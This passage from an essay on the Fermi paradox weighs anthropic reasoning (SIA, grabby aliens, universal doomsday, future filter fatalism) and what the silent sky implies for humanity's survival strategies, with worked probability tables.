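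Another problem arises if the universe is infinite. *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* points out that SIA requires us to be certain that the universe is infinite, because an infinite universe can contain infinitely many people like us. Counting those people then no longer helps, because their number would be infinite whether M was 0.001 or 10,000 per galaxy. A supporter of SIA can instead compare the number of people in equal volumes of space, but that additional rule needs its own defence.

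Rejecting SIA also creates problems. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. SSA needs a reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

Our existence can count as evidence in a weaker way. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) argues that estimates of the number of civilisations must allow for the one we know about. This makes it hard to accept models that predict far less than one in the observable universe, though we could still be alone in the Galaxy. The paper acknowledges that philosophers and statisticians dispute whether evidence we already had can be used this way.

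This weaker rule gives the pessimist very little support. If M is 0.001 per galaxy, a universe with 100 billion galaxies should still produce about 100 million civilisations. Someone would almost certainly exist whether M was 0.001 or 10,000, so the astronomer can't work out which it is from the bare fact that somebody exists. Her probability of near-universal failure stays at about 3 per cent unless she also gives extra weight to universes with more people like her.

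### The simulation reply

Xu and Shulman argue that Grace leaves out people in computer simulations. A civilisation that settled many galaxies could simulate people at our stage. If it used even a small fraction of its resources for this, the simulated people could vastly outnumber everyone who reached our stage naturally. Their situation would look just like ours from the inside, so under SIA we have to count them too.

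In Xu's example, an expanding civilisation simulates people in our apparent situation. It produces a trillion times as many of them per galaxy as there would be natural people in that situation if civilisations were common and never expanded. SIA then favours expansion with simulations by a trillion to one. Even someone who gave this only one chance in a million, because they doubted that such simulations are possible or that the people in them would be conscious, would end up favouring it by about a million to one.

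Xu concludes that SIA favours our being in a simulation run by a civilisation that did expand, and that it gives no strong reason to expect a late filter outside the simulation. Simulations are most numerous when civilisations expand often enough to use nearly all the resources within reach, which takes about one expanding civilisation per reachable region. Beyond that point, how many civilisations fail makes little difference to the number of simulations. If we are simulated, the empty sky might also be part of the program, and would then tell us little about the real universe.

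Xu and Shulman show what follows from SIA without endorsing it, and their result is a problem for anyone who relies on Grace's argument. Her conclusion requires a rule that lets the number of observers overwhelm almost any other evidence, and the same rule gives even more weight to the idea that we are simulated. Somebody who thinks our choices matter far more if we are not simulated might reasonably plan for that case alone. SIA would still favour a late filter in that case, but the conclusion would not extend beyond it, and SIA makes the case itself unlikely.

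### Grabby aliens

Hanson later proposed an explanation for the silence in which a high proportion of civilisations could survive. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, divide civilisations into quiet ones and "grabby" ones. Grabby civilisations expand at a constant speed, visibly change the regions they occupy, prevent new civilisations like ours from arising there, and stop only when they meet one another. The model has three parameters:

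- **Power.** The chance that a region has produced a grabby civilisation by time t grows in proportion to tⁿ, as in the hard-steps model. From the history of the Earth, Hanson and colleagues take n to be about 6, with 3 to 12 as a plausible range.
- **Birth rate.** They estimate how often grabby civilisations appear by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin, on the grounds that humanity has some chance of becoming one soon.
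- **Speed.** They estimate how fast grabby civilisations expand from the fact that we don't see any.

The main evidence for the model is that humanity seems to have arrived very early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly 2,000 times as long. If intelligence takes six hard steps, it is a million times as likely to evolve on a planet that stays habitable ten times as long. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, around small, long-lived stars. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of advanced life should arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

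Their calculation assumes that civilisations do not interfere with one another. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, any civilisation that evolves in an empty region must do so before then. In that case, we arrived at a normal time for a civilisation that sees an empty sky.

Selection also explains why we don't see grabby civilisations coming. A civilisation's light and its settlers both spread outwards from the place where it began, and it can be seen only from within the sphere its light has reached. The share of that sphere its settlers have filled is the cube of their speed as a fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light they have filled an eighth of it, at 90 per cent they have filled 73 per cent, and at 99 per cent they have filled 97 per cent. People who evolve in an empty place can therefore see a fast expander only from the thin outer shell that its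 light has reached and its settlers have not.

In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains that by the time we noticed a civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light, it would almost have reached us. Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations, if they exist, expand at more than half the speed of light, because we would probably see slower ones. They estimate that such civilisations begin about once per million galaxies and already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years.

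### How many quiet civilisations for each grabby one?

If grabby civilisations develop out of quiet ones, the ratio of quiet to grabby civilisations is roughly 1/q. The next table shows how high that ratio must be before we should expect even one other quiet civilisation in each of several places. The figures assume six hard steps and, where the lifetime matters, that quiet civilisations last a million years.

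| Where we expect one other quiet civilisation | Quiet civilisations per grabby one |
|---|---|
| Active anywhere at a time we could now be seeing | Over 1,000 |
| At any time in our Galaxy's past | Over 10,000 |
| Active in our Galaxy now | Over 10 million |

If M were 1, the silence of our Galaxy alone would allow q to be as high as 1. The limit here is over 10,000 times stricter because grabby civilisations from other galaxies could also have reached us. If civilisations like ours were common in every galaxy and often became grabby, one of them should have taken over this region long ago.

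It is therefore hard to be optimistic about both our future and finding neighbours. In a Twitter poll that one of the authors ran, the median answer was a ratio of about 2.5 for humanity. If that were right for civilisations in general, the chance that our Galaxy had ever contained another one would be at most about 1 in 4,000. In this model the silence doesn't show that civilisations usually fail, because they may be rare but often successful. Hanson and colleagues note, however, that higher ratios get more weight under SIA, in direct proportion to their size, which brings back Grace's pessimism.

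### Criticisms of the grabby model

The model relies on the hard-steps argument, which Mills and colleagues dispute. If intelligent life on Earth simply had to wait for oxygen, the chance of intelligence might not rise as steeply with time, and our early arrival would be less surprising.

In *Solar Hegemony*, the astronomer David Kipping (2025) offers another explanation. More than three-quarters of all stars are M dwarfs, which are smaller and longer-lived than the Sun, yet we orbit a larger star and live in the first 0.1 per cent of the period in which stars will shine. Kipping calculates that luck alone explains these two facts about 1,600 times less well than his alternative. He finds that a limit on how long planets can support observers doesn't explain the facts well on its own, and that some small stars must produce no observers at all. If planets can support observers for at most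 ten billion years, his analysis rules out observers around stars below about a third of the Sun's mass.

A deadline set by grabby aliens has a similar weakness, because it doesn't by itself explain why we are not orbiting one of the many M dwarfs that already exist. If no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, Hanson and colleagues' calculation with six hard steps still puts us among the earliest 10.6 per cent of civilisations at most, which is early but not early enough to require aliens as an explanation. Hanson and colleagues reply that ruling out small stars means assuming that advanced life has to follow a path like the Earth's, whereas it might also develop on ocean worlds, for example.

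Tristan Cook, who rebuilt the model in *replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, objects to how Hanson and colleagues reason from our position in time. He thinks it is a mistake to update on how long the Earth will remain habitable and also to ask how typical we are of all civilisations. Our early arrival is a puzzle mainly for people who compare us with civilisations that haven't appeared yet, as SSA can require. Under SIA, we count only people in our position, so adding many later civilisations doesn't make our position more surprising.

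The estimate of speed assumes that grabby civilisations exist. An empty sky is evidence that they expand fast, but also that there are none. If they are hard to see, as they would be in the quiet expansion that *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* describes, an empty sky is not evidence of speed. The model would still limit how common they are, but not what they look like. Hanson and colleagues accept that a subtle expansion could be slower than they estimate, and suggest searching the sky for large circular arcs where occupied regions end.

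Kipping and Lewis recognise that grabby aliens offer a way around their argument against a nearly full universe, since we would have to be in one of the remaining gaps. They think this is in tension with the cosmological principle, which holds that the universe looks much the same everywhere on large scales. The tension seems mild, because the model places civilisations at random and applies the same laws everywhere. Kipping and Lewis add that astronomers could test the idea by searching distant galaxies.

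### Survival and speed

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, use a similar picture of expanding civilisations but apply SIA to it. They ask what it implies about the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand, q, and the speed at which it could do so, written here as w, a fraction of the speed of light. Civilisations at our stage appear at an unknown rate γ. The number of people at our stage who now find themselves in unsettled space is proportional to

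$$\gamma\, e^{-\gamma q w^3 K}$$

Here K is a constant that depends on the history of the universe. The first γ counts the civilisations, and the exponential is the fraction of space that expanders have not yet reached. Olson and Ord treat every order of magnitude of γ as equally likely over a very wide range, which corresponds to a prior proportional to 1/γ. Adding up over all values of γ gives

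$$\int \gamma\, e^{-\gamma q w^3 K}\,\frac{d\gamma}{\gamma} \approx \frac{1}{q\,w^3 K}$$

So SIA divides the prior probability of each q by q, and of each speed w by w³, because lower values of either leave more room for people like us. If someone starts out thinking that q is equally likely to be one in two or one in 1,000, then after the update she should give one in 1,000 a probability of 99.8 per cent.

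In Olson and Ord's example, someone attends two equally convincing lectures, one implying a maximum speed of about 10 per cent of the speed of light and the other about 90 per cent. SIA makes her 99.9 per cent confident in the lower speed.

She can also take account of a sky survey that finds no expanding civilisations. If the survey would have found all of those whose light has reached us, the chance that it finds none is

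$$e^{-\gamma q(1-w^3)K}$$

Multiplying this by the earlier exponential gives $e^{-\gamma q K}$, which does not depend on the speed. Her probabilities for the speed therefore return to what they were before SIA, but the division by q remains. Applying Olson and Ord's formula to the two lectures shows that a less complete survey cancels only part of the shift in her probabilities for the speed.

| Share of visible expanders the survey would have found | Probability of the lower speed, after finding none |
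|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 50% | 63% |
| All | 50% |

No survey result would reverse the pessimism about q. Because γ is uncertain, even finding one or more expanding civilisations would change our estimate of γ and leave our estimate of q as it was. Only humanity's own successful expansion would restore the original estimate of q, and that would come too late to help us prepare.

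A civilisation might fail to expand because it chose to stay at home. But if expansion requires passing several independent tests that every civilisation faces, SIA makes each one look harder, so Olson and Ord conclude that the danger of extinction must be greater than we would otherwise think. How much greater depends on the priors. Someone already certain that no civilisation dies out, for example, would attribute the low q entirely to civilisations staying at home or to obstacles to travel.

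Olson and Ord suggest that progress in spaceflight could test this reasoning. If SIA is right, projects such as Breakthrough Starshot, which aims for 20 per cent of the speed of light, should prove frustratingly difficult. Easy success at much higher speeds would discredit SIA's predictions about both speed and extinction. But the test depends on how strongly SIA favours the lower speed, and the absence of visible expanders weakens that preference. If existing surveys would already have found half of all visible expanders, the lower speed has a probability of only 63 per cent under SIA, so fast spacecraft would be little evidence against it. Olson and Ord leave open what share existing surveys would have found.

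### Universal doomsday

Aaronson asks why we find ourselves in a small, early civilisation if expanding ones will contain trillions of times as many experiences. The grabby model does not explain this, and Hanson takes our position as a given. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) use it as evidence in *Universal Doomsday*. They disagree among themselves about SIA, but in this paper they set it aside and reason as if each of us were picked at random from everyone who actually exists.

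They suppose that there are many civilisations, and that a fraction f of them become long-lived and end up with R times as many members as the rest. The chance that a random person is in a short-lived civilisation, or in the equally small early part of a long-lived one, is

$$\frac{1}{1+f(R-1)}$$

If f is well above 1/R, this is about 1/(fR), so Gerig and colleagues also divide the prior probability of each value of f by that value, as Olson and Ord do for q. But long-lived civilisations matter here because they contain so many people, whereas for Olson and Ord they matter because they take up space where others could have evolved. Gerig and colleagues' argument doesn't use the silence, and in their model SIA would cancel the effect completely, because the number of people in our position doesn't depend on f.

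The prior for f determines how pessimistic the result is. If every value of f between 0 and 1 is equally likely and R is a million, humanity's chance of becoming long-lived falls from 50 per cent to 7 per cent. The traditional doomsday argument, applied to a single civilisation with the same starting chance, would give about one in a million.

The chance of survival is not close to zero because a uniform prior gives very little probability to very small values of f. Dividing by f only offsets this, so each factor of ten between one in a million and one, including the range above 10 per cent, ends up with about a sixth of the probability. The chance falls only with the logarithm of R, so it would still be nearly 5 per cent if R were a billion.

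Other priors give very different answers.

| Prior | R | Chance of survival before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threat, every survival rate equally likely | 1 million | 50% | 7% |
| Two such threats | 1 million | 25% | 1% |
| Three such threats | 1 million | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| About three threats on average, large numbers very unlikely | 1 billion | About 40% | 2% |
| About three threats on average, large numbers less unlikely | 1 billion | 40% | 4 in a million |

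In the last two rows, half of all civilisations survive each threat, and the chance of survival before the update is about the same. The rows differ in how quickly the prior probability falls as the number of threats rises. In the fourth row it follows a bell curve and falls very steeply, but in the last row it falls by only a quarter with each additional threat. The argument raises the probability of 20 or 30 threats, which was originally so low that it hardly affected the average.

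Gerig and colleagues think a few per cent is reasonable if there are not many threats, and they recommend that humanity invest in averting existential threats and settling space. But the astronomer in the earlier example would reach a much bleaker answer by the same method. She gave a prior probability of 1 per cent to only one civilisation in a million succeeding, whereas a uniform prior gives a probability of one in a million to the success rate being that low or lower. If R is a billion, her 1 per cent becomes about 99.98 per cent, without using SIA or any observation of the sky.

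## If other civilisations failed, must humanity?

Even if many civilisations reached our stage and almost all of them failed, we can forecast humanity's future from their record only if our odds are like theirs, which is the argument's last premise. Hanson relied on it in his blog post *Two Types of Future Filters*, where he wrote that if the filter still ahead is large, our chances of starting a visible expansion are slim. According to *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* (2020), a blogger's report of a lecture by the economist James Miller, Miller illustrated the idea by comparing humanity to someone about to climb a mountain who believes that everyone who tried before died in the process.

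### A base rate and one climber's odds

A base rate is the share of a whole group that succeeds. A climber who knows nothing about herself or the dead should take it as her own chance. If she knows that she is unusually fit, her chance may be better, but only if few of the dead were as fit as she is. Let φ be the share of civilisations with some trait and q the overall chance of success. By Bayes' rule,

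$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{trait}) = \frac{P(\text{trait}\mid\text{success})\times q}{\varphi} \le \frac{q}{\varphi}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 failed civilisations, assuming that survivors would be visible. The limits are the same 95 per cent limits as before, applied to the civilisations with the trait as a smaller group that also left no survivors.

| Share with the trait | How many of 10,000 | Upper limit on their chance of success |
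|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5,000 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 3 | 63% |

Given the silence, humanity would have even odds of surviving only if it had a trait that no more than about four of the others had. The trait must also affect survival, and we need some reason to think it does besides the fact that we have it, because rare traits are easy to find. Fourteen independent yes-or-no facts about a species make 16,384 combinations, so humanity's combination is probably unique among 10,000 civilisations, but the same is true of each civilisation that failed.

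Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons since 1945. Ćirković thought this survival was at least a vague argument against the old idea that civilisations destroy themselves as soon as they discover nuclear power. But it does little to distinguish us from civilisations that failed, since most of them could also have been lucky for eighty years before something stopped them.

Knowing that the galaxy is silent doesn't set us apart either. If no civilisation ever became visible, every civilisation saw a sky as empty as ours. Any species with telescopes and some probability theory could have concluded that civilisations almost never survive advanced technology, and taken precautions.

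Arriving late might help humanity a little. Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, quote a 2017 paper in which Miller and Felton advise astronomers to look for knowledge that earlier civilisations could not have had. Their example is dark energy (whatever is speeding up the expansion of the universe), which would qualify if nobody could have detected it a billion years ago. But if 10,000 civilisations arose at an even rate over ten billion years, about 1,000 of them arose in the last billion and could have had the same knowledge.

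Someone might still give humanity a 1 per cent chance of having a decisive advantage, one that would give it an even chance of success. Its overall chance of success would then be about 0.5 per cent, some 17 times the limit on the average. But if all 10,000 civilisations had made the same estimate for themselves and been right on average, about 50 of them would have succeeded. To justify the higher figure for humanity, we would need evidence that the others would have lacked.

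We have never observed another civilisation, so we can't tell which of our traits are rare. The base rate of survival is therefore the natural starting estimate of our own chances, but only a default. Ćirković points out that being typical is different from being placed at random, since a random place in the universe would almost certainly lie in the empty space between galaxies. We can be typical only relative to a group, and the pessimist's group consists of species we know nothing about.

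### Why the careful would have to fail as well

Turchin (2018) argues in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* that no ordinary catastrophe explains the silence, because among thousands of species some should be cautious and some lucky. A species that united before it discovered nuclear weapons would not face nuclear war, and another might decide against developing some other dangerous technology. Turchin concludes that a universal danger must lie "on the meta-level", in the way technology develops as a whole. He suggests that progress might be so rapid that ever stronger means of destruction reach small groups and individuals, or that a civilisation might lose the ability to foresee the future as its world grows more complex, or run out of all its resources at once.

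Even civilisations that had been warned of the danger would have to fail. If only one in 100 of our 10,000 civilisations drew the right lesson from the silence and took precautions, that makes 100 that did so, and all of them failed. According to the table, precautions like theirs would then work at most 3 per cent of the time.

A danger that nobody can see coming would fit, such as the physics experiment mentioned earlier that wrecks the planet. Turchin and Yampolskiy use a thought experiment to show why surprises may be the larger threat. It starts with 1,000 possible disasters, each with a probability of one in 10,000. If new evidence makes one of them 100 times as likely, its probability rises to 1 per cent, but there is still a 9.5 per cent chance that at least one of the other 999 happens. The number 1,000 is arbitrary, so the example shows only how neglected dangers could add up.

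A danger that everyone sees might also explain the silence if no faction could safely hold back while its rivals went ahead. Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that a civilisation might doom itself through caution if it refused to build AI and AI was the only way to manage the risks of engineered germs and other technologies.

A danger that people can study in advance and reduce is a much less plausible explanation for the silence. If careful work could make a singularity reasonably safe, some of the 10,000 species would have done that work and survived. The better the prospects for making AI safe, the harder it is to believe that AI explains the silence.

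A late filter would have to stop almost every civilisation, which is a reason to doubt that one exists. Alexander (2014), in *Don't Fear the Filter*, finds it hard to believe that almost every advanced civilisation would succumb even to unfriendly AI. Turchin himself leans towards the view that a typical galaxy has fewer than one civilisation.

### Future filter fatalism

In *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), Carl Shulman draws a bleaker conclusion about anything humanity might try. He starts from a story that the philosophers Gibbard and Harper used as a puzzle about rational choice. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, and Death finds him there. Death knew they would meet in Aleppo because his forecast had already allowed for the man's reaction.

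A low base rate of survival also reflects whatever civilisations did to save themselves. If almost all of them fail, they almost never adopt a strategy that works. Shulman therefore argues that the mere fact that we adopt some strategy S is "strong evidence that S won't work".

An example shows how strong the evidence can be. Suppose there were 10,000 earlier civilisations, and no civilisation succeeds without S. S either gives a civilisation that adopts it a 50% chance of success or does nothing, and either one civilisation in ten adopts it or one in 100,000 does. All four combinations start out equally likely.

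| Does S work? | Who adopts it | Prior | Chance that we adopt it | Chance of an empty sky | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 in 10 | 0.25 | 0.1 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Yes | 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.00001 | 0.95 | 0.0000024 |
| No | 1 in 10 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.025 |
| No | 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.0000025 |

The silence alone lowers the probability that S works from 50 per cent to about 32 per cent. Once we learn that humanity adopts S, the probability falls to about one in 10,000. Our adopting S suggests that many civilisations choose it, and if a common strategy worked, there would be survivors for us to see.

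Shulman says we could expect S to succeed only if we thought it very good on its merits and were very confident that we were highly unusual in adopting it, or anything as good. A bizarre fluke that made S possible might justify that confidence, but awareness of the Great Filter would not, because many other civilisations would have been aware of it too.

"Fatalism" is a slightly misleading name for this argument. Adopting S is evidence that S will fail, but it doesn't cause S to fail. The argument also gives no reason to do nothing, since many of the failed civilisations presumably did nothing. Shulman accepts that a strategy might improve our chances and still leave us almost certain to fail.

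### What effort is worth

If near-universal failure is only probable, most of the value of trying to survive may come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Suppose an astronomer is 90 per cent confident that civilisations at our stage have a one in a million chance of surviving. She puts the other 10 per cent on humanity being alone, with a 50 per cent chance. A safety programme would double the chance in the first case, or raise it to 51 per cent in the second. The programme uses up 100 units of value, and humanity's survival is worth a million. Weighted by her confidence, the first case adds 0.9 units to the programme's expected benefit and the second adds 1,000.

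| | Probability | Value of the programme in that case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-universal failure | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Even odds | 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The programme is worth about ten times what it costs, and almost all of that value comes from the second row. It would stop being worthwhile only if she were more than 99 per cent sure of near-universal failure.

The example assumes that survival is equally valuable in both cases and that the value of a chance at a great good is proportional to its probability, even when that probability is small. It also assumes that the programme only doubles the tiny chance. A programme that removed the filter would be worth far more.

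Finally, it counts only humanity's survival. The post *Late Great Filter Is Not Bad News* instead uses updateless decision theory, under which we choose as if deciding for every copy of ourselves in every possible universe. Effort against a late filter then helps the universes that have one and wastes resources in those with only an early filter. But more civilisations like ours exist in the late-filter universes. If 10,000 of them make the astronomer's choice, and each one's survival counts equally, the first row contributes 9,000 units instead of 0.9. Most of the programme's value then comes from the worlds where the pessimist is right, so pessimism becomes a reason for more effort. Like SIA, this theory gives great weight to universes with many civilisations like ours.

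### Would earlier civilisations have tried it?

In the passage that Turchin and Yampolskiy quote, Miller and Felton argue that, given the silence, we should steer away from the most obvious strategies, because earlier civilisations would almost certainly have tried anything cheap that looked likely to work.

Turchin and Yampolskiy propose that humanity could use a random generator to decide which technologies to abandon. They draw on Gibbard and Harper's puzzle, in which a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in the city he predicts the man will choose. If the man tossed a coin that Death couldn't predict, he could escape half the time. In Turchin and Yampolskiy's version, the threat is not Death's foresight but that we are typical, which leads us to the same mistake as other civilisations.

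They don't expect randomising to help much. If it saved one civilisation in ten and 100 had tried it, ten would be visible. They therefore suggest that after 100 failures, humanity should make about seven random yes-or-no choices. These have 128 possible outcomes and would give humanity at best about a 1 per cent chance of survival. They also recognise that randomising could itself be the filter if every civilisation does it and none follows the best plan, so they suggest first tossing another coin to decide whether to randomise at all.

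In a comment on the 2018 forum version of *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Vladimir Slepnev objected using the example of students guessing which fruit an examiner is thinking of. If an equally clever student has already failed, the next student should avoid the obvious answer, and after N failures, the next should give the (N + 1)th most obvious answer. The reply was that civilisations don't know how many came before them. If they all guess that 100 did, they all give the same answer and fail.

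A version with two students shows why tossing a coin can help. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the answer is apple and a 40 per cent chance that it is pear, and neither student knows who goes first. If both say apple, the chance that at least one passes is 60 per cent. If each tosses a coin to choose, it is 75 per cent. A student who knows only that nobody has passed before her also does better with the coin. Her chance of passing is then 50 per cent, compared with 43 per cent if both say apple.

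But thousands of species with different bodies and histories would already have tried many different paths without randomising. Randomising could also do harm if the argument is wrong. If giving up useful technologies lowered humanity's chance of survival from 50 to 40 per cent in the astronomer's hopeful case, her overall estimate would fall by one percentage point. In the other case, after 10,000 failures, randomising gives humanity at best a one in 10,000 chance by Turchin and Yampolskiy's reasoning, which adds less than a hundredth of a point. They call the idea a last resort, and it also requires more global coordination than humanity has.

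**Staying hidden.** Paul Almond suggested a policy, also discussed by Turchin and Yampolskiy, under which humanity would never become visible unless it found good evidence that no late filter threatens it. The policy works better the more civilisations follow it. If others reason as we do, they are hiding too, and the sky would look empty even if none of them had died out. This could make the silence less frightening, but it wouldn't protect anyone from AI or germs. Our choice to hide would also be very weak evidence that more than 99.9 per cent of other species had done the same.

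Garrett recommends settling other planets early as insurance against AI, an obvious precaution that earlier civilisations would have tried. We could not see a colony within its founders' own solar system, so many civilisations may have had one. If civilisations that survive go on to become visible, the silence implies that such colonies almost never led to anything larger.

Even if the argument is wrong, early settlement would shorten the period in which one disaster could kill everyone. *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means for the Future* cites a calculation that humanity could begin settling the Galaxy in 2614 at the earliest, but Turchin thinks self-replicating probes may be possible within 100 years. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have about a 56 per cent chance of surviving until 2614 and a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century.

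Turchin and Yampolskiy say that launching such probes would be evidence that the filter was behind us. That is reasonable if the probes can found lasting settlements. They also mention a powerful radio transmitter, which might warn other species but would make humanity visible without making it safer.

Turchin and Yampolskiy list slowing the development of dangerous technology as an option, and it is a natural response to Turchin's worry about rapid progress. But some species would probably have been slow by temperament. Even if they took a million years longer than we did, most would have had time to become visible, yet we see none, so slowness can't reliably get a species past a late filter.

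Outside that scenario, a delay helps if it removes more danger than it adds. If other risks are 0.1 per cent a year, waiting 50 years lowers humanity's chance of survival by about a twentieth. If the extra time raised the chance of surviving a singularity from 50 to 60 per cent, the overall chance would still rise to about 57 per cent. A delay of 500 years with the same benefit would lower it to about 36 per cent.

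### When two risks are better than one

Miller and Felton thought the silence should make us slightly more willing to build a self-improving AI as a way of escaping other dangers. An attempt that went badly wrong could produce a misaligned machine that spreads visibly through the universe, and we see no such machines, so civilisations may rarely have tried this. The argument is a weak reason to build one, because other dangers may have killed most civilisations before they could try, and the strategy could be a bad one even if few have tried it.

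Miller's claim that two existential risks can be better than one rests on the same observation. As Turchin and Yampolskiy summarise his reasoning, because we see no AIs, evidence that AI is dangerous is also evidence that other civilisations are absent and that the filter is early. Someone who fears a late filter can therefore find some comfort in evidence that AI is dangerous.

Miller makes the stronger claim that evidence for both risks can be more reassuring than evidence for one. This can hold if the evidence comes from a method of judging risks that may be faulty. Suppose at most one of the two risks is real, and each has a prior probability of 10 per cent. Suppose also that we are 90 per cent sure our method is sound, in which case it indicates a risk only if that risk is real. If the method is faulty, it indicates each risk half the time, whether or not that risk is real.

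| Threats for which we find evidence | Probability that neither is real |
|---|---|
| One | 17% |
| Both | 80% |

Evidence for both AI risk and a late filter returns us to our original estimate of the danger only if the two findings share a source of error. Both threats can't be real, so finding both would then show that the method must be faulty. If the evidence for AI risk came from experiments and the evidence for a late filter came from astronomy, one could be misleading without casting doubt on the other. In that case, evidence for both would be worse news than evidence for one. Suppose each body of evidence is 50 times as likely if its threat is real. The probability that neither threat is real is then about 14 per cent with evidence for one and 7 per cent with evidence for both.

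The blogger who reported Miller's lecture doubted that the threats exclude each other, since an AI might destroy itself by mistake. If the comfort comes from learning that other civilisations are absent, it reduces only the worry about a late filter, and the evidence that AI is dangerous would be as worrying as before.
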